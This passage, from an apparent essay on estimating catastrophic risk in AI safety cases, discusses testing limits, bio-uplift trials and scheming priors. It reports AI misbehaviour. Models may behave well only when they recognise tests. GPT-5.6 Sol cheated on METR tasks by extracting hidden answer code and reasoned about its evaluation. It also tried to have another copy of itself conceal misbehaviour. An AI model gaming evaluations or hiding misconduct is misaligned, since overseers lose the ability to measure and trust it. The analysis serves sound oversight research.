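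Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a laboratory running 10,000 copies day and night would wait about 114 years for the first failure. They also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together only once in 100 million, provided that their failures are independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and confirming the one-in-100-million rate by testing would take 300 million runs without a joint failure. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of its monitor also assumes that the failures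 are independent.

A reviewer can accept a stronger claim than the tests alone support if she already had good reason to believe it. Suppose a system either never fails or fails once in 10,000 tasks, and it passes 30,000 tests. A reviewer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now see a 5% chance that the system fails once in 10,000 tasks. One who was 99% sure of that failure rate beforehand should still give it an 83% chance.

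Aircraft software doesn't behave better because someone is testing it, but an AI model might. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the rest provide any information, and the rule becomes

p ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − r)]

With 30,000 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises 90% of them and 1 in 100 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. The developer usually doesn't know *r*, so it can't calculate the correction. Even if the model recognises none of the trials, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that the requests it receives after release may differ substantially from those testers tried, and may lead to unexpected failures. In either case, more tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without making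 it more reliable.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A risk model for biological weapons needs a different input, uplift. The best public measurement for beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

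Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial.

| What the estimate describes | Success with AI divided by success without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| The core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
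| A typical task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The trial was too small to show that AI gives no benefit, though a developer could truthfully write that it found no significant one. The first row is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would take roughly 440 people in each group.

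The pooled estimate is more informative, and it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it describes single tasks rather than a whole project. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. These steps do not amount to an attack, however, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or join the tasks together.

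Developers have also since replaced the models in the trial. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

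A later analysis suggests that repeating the study could give a different result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Originally, 56 people were recorded as having requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. Language models had often given the others bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

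Suppose better advice had put all 60 people who requested materials in the position of those 29, and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would then have finished the task, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. The uplift for this task would have been about 1.8, rather than the trial's figure of slightly less than 1. This probably overstates the uplift from AI, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work.

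Studies of computer-based tasks give larger figures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Using this figure instead of the laboratory figure of 1.42 would nearly triple the estimated risk. The laboratory figure is better for physical work, and the computer-based figure may suit the planning that comes before it.

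Newer trials also lag behind model releases. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 people at several skill levels attempted hacking challenges with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025.

Even an exact measurement of uplift would not show how much the total risk changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would double. A formula that multiplies the number of attackers, attempts and success rates would make it five times as high. The forecasters' answer makes sense if, for example, novices account for a quarter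 of the risk, because a fivefold increase in that quarter doubles the total (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2).

### How errors multiply

Suppose a risk model multiplies five factors, and an analyst is 90% sure of each to within a factor of three either way. If her uncertainty about each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, then the errors add up on the logarithmic scale. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of factors:

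3^√5 ≈ 12

The analyst therefore knows the product to within a factor of about 12 either way, and the top of her 90% range is about 136 times the bottom. If all the errors go in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the factor is

3⁵ = 243

The errors in the five estimates can easily be correlated. An expert who overrates AI may overrate its effect on every step, and a single belief about how capable the next model will be can influence all five estimates. Even a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of errors (on the logarithmic scale) raises the uncertainty in the product from a factor of 12 to a factor of 38.

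Better data on one input only slightly reduces the uncertainty in the product. Learning one of the five factors exactly would reduce it from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. The pooled estimate from the biology trial is accurate to within a factor of about 1.9 either way, and using it for one of the five factors would reduce that factor of 12 to about 10. Splitting the model into more steps helps only if the analyst knows the new steps better than the old ones. A product of ten independent factors, each known to within a factor of three, is uncertain by a factor of 32.

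### The mean and the median

Multiplication also pulls the mean of an estimate above its median, the value that is as likely to be too high as too low. An error by a factor of 12 upwards adds far more to the average than an error by a factor of 12 downwards takes away. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. In the example with independent errors, σ is about 1.49, and the mean is three times the median. If the five errors move together, σ is 3.34 and the mean is about 264 times the median, at least for a quantity with no upper limit, such as damage in dollars.

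*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, applies this reasoning to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Its author asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each of six steps towards that outcome. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Yet the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

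These figures can come from the same survey because one low answer is enough to make the whole product low. Five steps at 90% and one at 1% multiply to 0.6%. Suppose 15% of the answers to each of the six questions are very low. If one answer to each question is drawn at random, 62% of the resulting sets will include at least one very low answer, so the median product will be tiny.

But this result depends on treating the answers as independent. If the same 15% of people gave all the low answers, only 15% of the products would be very low, and the median would be high. The essay's author acknowledges that the result holds only under specific assumptions about structure. The spread of answers also measures disagreement among 42 volunteers, which may not match the uncertainty any of them should have.

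Which figure a decision needs is a separate question. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its system's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million. The chance that a catastrophe will actually happen this year is the mean:

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1 in 10,000

A company that used the median to weigh the harm would understate it a hundredfold. The median is still useful for indicating which situation the company is probably in. The essay recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, which is good advice here. If a study could settle the question, the company could release the system in nine cases out of ten and hold it back in the tenth.

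The mean is also harder to defend than the median. If the developer's 10% were really 5%, the mean would fall by almost half while the median stayed the same. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility the developer considers unlikely and probably knows least about.

### The record of expert judgement

Where tests and trials can provide no more evidence, a safety case relies on expert judgement. The Space Shuttle offers a rare check on expert estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

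If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The engineers had no better shuttle statistics than the managers, but earlier rockets were a useful reference class. Feynman described a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Adjusting that rate for the extra care taken with a crew on board gave an estimate close to the engineers'. Even the complete shuttle record of two losses in 135 flights is consistent with any rate from about 0.2% to 5%, and NASA changed the shuttle after each accident.

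Risk estimates can vary widely even when nobody has an obvious reason to want a low number. In the European ASSURANCE project, which Kurt Lauridsen, Igor Kozine and colleagues summarised in 2002, seven teams of specialists separately analysed the same ammonia storage site. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude, and they also disagreed considerably about the consequences. Yet the teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most. Similarly, the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of causes fared better than its totals.

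Forecasts about AI have been both too low and too high. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Before the biology trial, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. This time the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Expert estimates in a safety case therefore can't be corrected by always moving them in one direction or by always preferring the same kind of expert.

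The biology forecast was wrong mainly about how hard the tasks were. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, which implies that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. That ratio is within the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62. After the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together. Their agreement is reassuring only if the trial's results are evidence about outbreaks, because people can also converge on a wrong answer.

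Organisers of an elicitation like SaferAI's can check experts' calibration by including questions whose answers they already know, a method the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. If an expert gives ten ranges with 90% confidence and only five contain the true value, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. But the check works only for ordinary quantities, not very small probabilities. Suppose the organisers want to show with 95% confidence that events she rates at 1 in 10,000 happen less often than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, which applies to forecasters as it does to machines, they would need 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events happening.

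### How exact each kind of evidence is

| Evidence | What a safety case can claim from it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 clean tests | Failure on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | The model can't tell tests from real use |
| A laboratory trial with 153 people | Uplift on a typical task to within a factor of about 2 | The models and users resemble those in the trial |
| Five factors, each known to within a factor of 3 | The product to within a factor of about 12 | Errors are independent and the formula is right |
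| Experts' estimates of rare accidents | The rough order of magnitude at best, and often a ranking of causes | The experts have relevant experience and no stake in the answer |

On this evidence, a developer should state the risk of a catastrophe as a range that spans at least a factor of ten, and usually a factor of 100 or more. A good model and a careful panel might support an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, but not one as exact as 1 in 14,000. If separate analyses put two systems' risks at 2 and 5 in 100,000, a reviewer should not prefer one system on that basis.

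A developer may be unable to tell whether a risk is below a limit even when the limit is ten times its central estimate. If the central estimate is 1 in 10,000 and could be off by a factor of 12 either way, the risk could be as high as 1.2 in 1,000, slightly above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration.

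## Hidden assumptions and the chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a range that spans a factor of 100 can miss the true risk if the analysis behind it is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound,

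P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk from its system at 1 in a million, which is P(X | A). A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Her own estimate is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. The possibility of a flaw accounts for ten of those 11. If the developer refined its analysis until the stated risk fell to 1 in a billion, her estimate would only fall from 11 to 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would bring it down to 6.

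The correction matters much less when the stated risk is high. If the developer had reported a risk of 1 in 100, a 1% chance of a flaw would barely change the total, even if the risk given a flaw were 1 in 20. A possible flaw therefore matters much more when the developer has to meet a strict limit. With a 1% chance of a flaw, a system can meet the limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues only if the risk given a flaw is below 1 in 100,000. To meet the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, the risk given a flaw only has to be somewhat below 10%.

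### How often sound-looking arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of scientific papers as a rough guide to P(not A), the chance that an analysis is wrong. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. This is a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, since many never lead to a retraction. The rate for safety cases could well be higher, because they are long and the company that writes one usually wants to release the system.

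"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws in an analysis into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Checking the arithmetic in a safety case would catch only errors of calculation, and errors of theory are especially hard to rule out for AI, where there is little tested theory.

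Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, but they also examine an earlier particle collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A key analysis in the collider's safety report used about 30 steps to put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

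The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived countless natural collisions of the same kind. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers will always find their own planet intact, however dangerous such collisions are, because nobody is left to observe the other outcome. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in an argument doesn't always mean that the risk is higher than stated. But when the stated risk is already tiny, almost any other value would be larger.

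*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure an argument is correct, so the figure is almost no help in deciding how worried to be.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument provides no information, so one natural choice is the risk the reviewer would have assumed without reading the safety case. Suppose a safety case states a risk of 1 in a million, and two reviewers agree that it has a 1% chance of being flawed. If one would otherwise have assumed a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 10, their final estimates are about 2 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The formula can't settle their disagreement, but they can use it to see that they should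 be arguing about what risk to assume without the safety case.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. Suppose it leads someone to revise a risk estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. If there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the original estimate should stand, the probability-weighted average risk is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

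### A worst case from software engineering

British regulators faced a similar difficulty in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure. Regulators reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that a limit of once in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because there was stronger support for the reliability of a simpler hardware system. They accepted the software, and later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

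Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some of the reasoning at the time seemed to go like this: we are fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so we can treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. They worked out when that is justified. Suppose an expert has doubt *x* that the probability of failure is at most *p*, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the probability is exactly *p* if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. The expected probability of failure could then be as high as

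(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

Suppose an expert is "fairly confident" that a probability is below 1 in 10,000. Her statement alone justifies only the upper bound found by setting the risk given a flaw to 1 in the formula of Ord and colleagues. For that bound to be 1 in 1,000, she must be 99.91% confident that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, which is far more than "fairly confident".

The same calculation applies to an AI developer that is "95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.1%". Here *x* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.001, so the expected risk could be as high as 5.1%, almost all of it from the 5% chance that the estimate is wrong.

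Real experts' doubts can matter nearly as much. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes an experiment in which 12 experts judged a safety function for a nuclear plant. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but their answers implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100.

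The worst case is too pessimistic if someone can rule out the disaster it assumes. Suppose the AI developer can show that, even if its claim is wrong, the risk is at most 100 times the stated limit. The expected risk is then at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a cap is harder to defend, and a developer that doesn't know why its argument might fail can hardly estimate how large the risk would be if it did.

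Operation without failures also supports a stronger claim, because even one success rules out a system that is certain to fail. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before the system has run, the lowest failure probability she can safely claim is about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,700.

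When the risk is expressed as a yearly probability of catastrophe, each "demand" is a year. By the same method, one year without a catastrophe would lower the AI developer's worst case from 5.1% to 1.4%, and ten years would lower it to about 0.3%. These figures hold only if the system and its use stay the same throughout, but frontier developers replace their models far more often than that.

A worst case derived for one measure of risk can also be too optimistic for another. After ten clean years, the expected risk is highest if the doubtful 5% stands for a yearly risk of about 9%. Ten clean years are good evidence against a risk that high, so under this worst case the developer's confidence that the risk is below 0.1% would seem to rise from 95% to 98%. But if the doubtful 5% stands for a risk only just above 0.1%, ten clean years are no evidence against it and the confidence stays at 95%.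 *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that this kind of mistake always makes the system look better than it should. The method is still developing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases for the chance that software will keep running without failure.

### Did the tests find everything the model can do?

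For AI, much of the doubt comes from a few assumptions that many estimates share. One is that testing has revealed the model's full ability. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

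| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the last equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a company's policy required stronger safeguards above 50 hours, whether the model needed them would depend on the scoring rule.

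The range in the first row contains neither of the other estimates. It covers uncertainty from the limited number of tasks, but not uncertainty about how to score cheating, which more tasks of the same kind would not resolve. Scoring cheating as failure understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly, while scoring it as success overstates the model's skill at ordinary programming, although an ability to break into a test environment may be dangerous in itself.

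METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged the risk from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable, but it replaces an assumption about scoring with the assumptions that OpenAI's scores are a good guide and that this model did not depart from the trend.

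### Will the model behave the same way in use?

A second assumption is that a model behaves in tests as it will after release. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. It added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are sensible, but together they mean that a clean test result can be reassuring or worrying, depending on how likely the reviewer thought deception was before the test.

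The dependence is easy to calculate. Scheming means that a model deliberately hides its aims from its developers. By Bayes' rule,

odds of scheming after the tests = odds before × P(results | scheming) / P(results | no scheming)

Suppose the results are five times as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. Three reviewers agree on this but start with different probabilities of scheming, 1%, 10% and 50%. After taking the results into account, they end at 0.2%, 2.2% and 17%.

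Greenblatt expects estimates of scheming to be highly sensitive to priors in this way. For AI systems that outperform the best human experts, he could imagine lowering his estimate only to around 3%, even if every kind of evidence looked favourable, which he thinks unlikely. His rough guess at an acceptable level of existential risk is 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Monitoring and restrictions might reduce the risk by a factor of ten, but he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even this and stay competitive.

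These figures are one researcher's judgements, and someone with a prior of 1% could reasonably accept a system that Greenblatt would reject. More tests help the two agree only if a scheming model is less likely to pass them than a model that isn't scheming. A developer should therefore report the strength of its evidence separately from its final estimate, so that each reviewer can combine the evidence with their own prior.

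### Safeguards, attackers and the world outside

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently, which is the same weakness as in multiplying the failure rates of software versions that vote. A filter and a monitor that each miss 1 attack in 100 will together miss only 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 200 if half the attacks that get past the filter use a method that also fools the monitor. Problems within an organisation can also make safeguards fail together. Barrett and colleagues consider a hypothetical developer that promises to detect any new type of cyberattack within a day, update its safety case within five more days, and take the AI offline within another day. One overstretched team or one budget cut could delay all three.

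The promise to detect attacks within a day also assumes that attackers don't adapt, although they have good reason to avoid detection. Novel cyberattacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks even without AI. Safeguards can also weaken quickly. Suppose 1% of attackers know how to get around a safeguard in the first month after release, and the share doubles every month until all of them do. Over the year, an average of 52% can get around it, so an estimate based on the first month would be too low by a factor of about 50. If defenders improve as well, the error could be smaller, or the estimate could even be too high, as might happen with SaferAI's models, which hold defences fixed.

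Estimates of uplift also depend on having the right baseline. If AI doubles the yearly risk of an attack, it adds 1 in 10,000 when the baseline is 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 1,000 when the baseline is 1 in 1,000. The right baseline is unclear for new kinds of attack. The hypothetical case in Barrett and colleagues includes the argument that because no novel cyberattack has yet caused more than $1 billion in losses within a week of detection, an AI-enabled one won't either. That inference is weak because novel attacks are by definition unlike past ones.

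Finally, an estimate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, but stated that this judgement depended on there being no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances. Stating such conditions is good practice, because a developer that later gives the model new tools can see that the judgement no longer applies.

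### Writing assumptions down and varying them

A developer can make all its assumptions visible in this way by keeping a register. Each entry should state an assumption, what would show that it is false, and how much the estimate would then change. In the invented register below, the yearly risk is 10 in a million if every assumption holds, and the limit is 100 in a million.

| Assumption | Sign that it is false | Risk if it alone is false, per million a year |
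|---|---|---|
| Tests drew out the model's full ability | Outsiders get much better results from the model | 30 |
| The filter and the monitor fail independently | One method gets past both | 50 |
| Attackers don't share ways around the safeguards | A working method appears on a forum | 40 |
| The baseline without AI is right | New records show more attempted attacks | 20 |

The last column is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. No single false assumption takes the risk above the limit, but the effects multiply. If any two of the first three assumptions are false, the risk is between 120 and 200, and if all four are false, it is 1,200.

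A joint analysis also considers how likely the assumptions are to be false together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being false. If they are independent, the expected risk is

10 × 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.1 ≈ 24 in a million

where each factor is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the effect of that assumption. If instead there is a 10% chance that all four are false, perhaps because the same overconfident team made every judgement, and otherwise all four are true, the expected risk is

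0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 129 in a million

The system passes in the first case and fails in the second, although no single assumption has become less likely to be true. A safety case that reports only the one-at-a-time results would not show this failure. The joint analysis is also uncertain, because the developer has to guess how the assumptions are linked, usually with little data. The developer should at least test the most damaging plausible combination and report whether the system still meets the limit.

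Like a list of hazards, a register of assumptions can include only what someone has thought of. In 1999, no register for the Brookhaven collider would have listed the assumption that observers could have seen the Earth destroyed. Finding such an assumption usually takes someone who thinks about the problem differently.

### Independent teams and independent arguments

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and, better still, reach the conclusion by a separate route. They praise the analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three separate arguments, all of which would have to fail before there was reason to worry. The first is that any such black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have done visible damage.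 Even if both of these arguments were wrong, the survival of very dense stars shows that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

In the example with a stated risk of 1 in a million, suppose a second team produces a separate argument that also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the reviewer's estimate falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. If half of the possible flaws affect both arguments, for instance because both teams rely on the same tests, the estimate falls only to about 6 in a million. A second team that uses the developer's own capability results may be good at catching arithmetic mistakes, but it can't do much if the model hid its abilities from everyone.

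Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing the assessors into a blue team, which tries to estimate the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work and then revise their own.

Restricted access and contract terms can limit how independent an outside team is. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

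### Looking for defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. It can be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. For example, a successful drill may seem to show that a company can take its AI offline within a day. Evidence that executives would ignore the procedure when a shutdown was expensive is a defeater, because the drill didn't test whether they would follow it then.

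Barrett and colleagues recommend searching for defeaters in three stages. The team that writes the safety case first attacks its own argument, for instance by imagining that the argument has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not help write the case then look for further weaknesses, and finally outsiders do the same. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

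They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out, but the comparison leaves out the judge. If the developer decides which objections it has answered, the side that wants to release the system also acts as the judge. For the biases to cancel, a regulator or another outside body would need to make that decision.

Once people have identified the defeaters, someone has to estimate how likely each one is to hold. Barrett and colleagues tested using language models instead of experts for this. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and divided 40 roles among them, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and then answered again. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate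 gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed consistent.

They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and have since resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated on this set, even though the humans could use more recent information. But good calibration doesn't require much insight. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely.

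The panel then assigned probabilities to eight known defeaters of a published template for arguing that an AI is incapable of serious cyberattacks. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and so get past the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the answers usually varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

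This consistency shows that the procedure is reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues value because others can check it. The answers could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they play. Most of these defeaters also have no date when the answer will be known, unlike the Metaculus questions. The 19% for scheming is particularly hard to interpret because it depends on a prior that nobody has examined. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from language models.

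If the figures were even roughly right, P(not A) would probably be high. The most likely defeater has a probability of 73%, so the chance that at least one of the eight holds must be 73% or more. If the eight were independent, it would be over 99.9%. The template is unfinished, and a developer would be expected to fix most of these problems before relying on it, but the remaining doubts would still add up. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a fragment of the argument with just seven independent parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Graydon and Holloway's criticisms are a reason to distrust the exact result, but the calculation still makes the 1% chance of a flaw in the first example look optimistic for a full safety case.

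A team with many defeaters has to choose which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose a score, which with equal weights is

priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence if it doesn't) / effort

In their example, the possibility that attacks go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the possibility that executives delay a shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. Adding a defeater's probability to its effect on the conclusion is a mistake if the aim is to find the doubts that matter. A defeater with a probability of 0.9 and no effect on the conclusion would score 1.5 for the same effort as the first, and rank above both. Multiplying probability by effect would give it a score of zero.

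Some defeaters will remain however long the team works. A developer that relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack can't be sure that the monitoring will recognise them, and it can't estimate the resulting risk without knowing what the attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasising resilience more in such cases. For example, backups that let a hospital or power company recover quickly would limit the damage even if the developer's argument were wrong. They would reduce P(X | not A), the term that the developer's analysis is least able to estimate, without changing P(not A).

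## How developers and laws express acceptable risk

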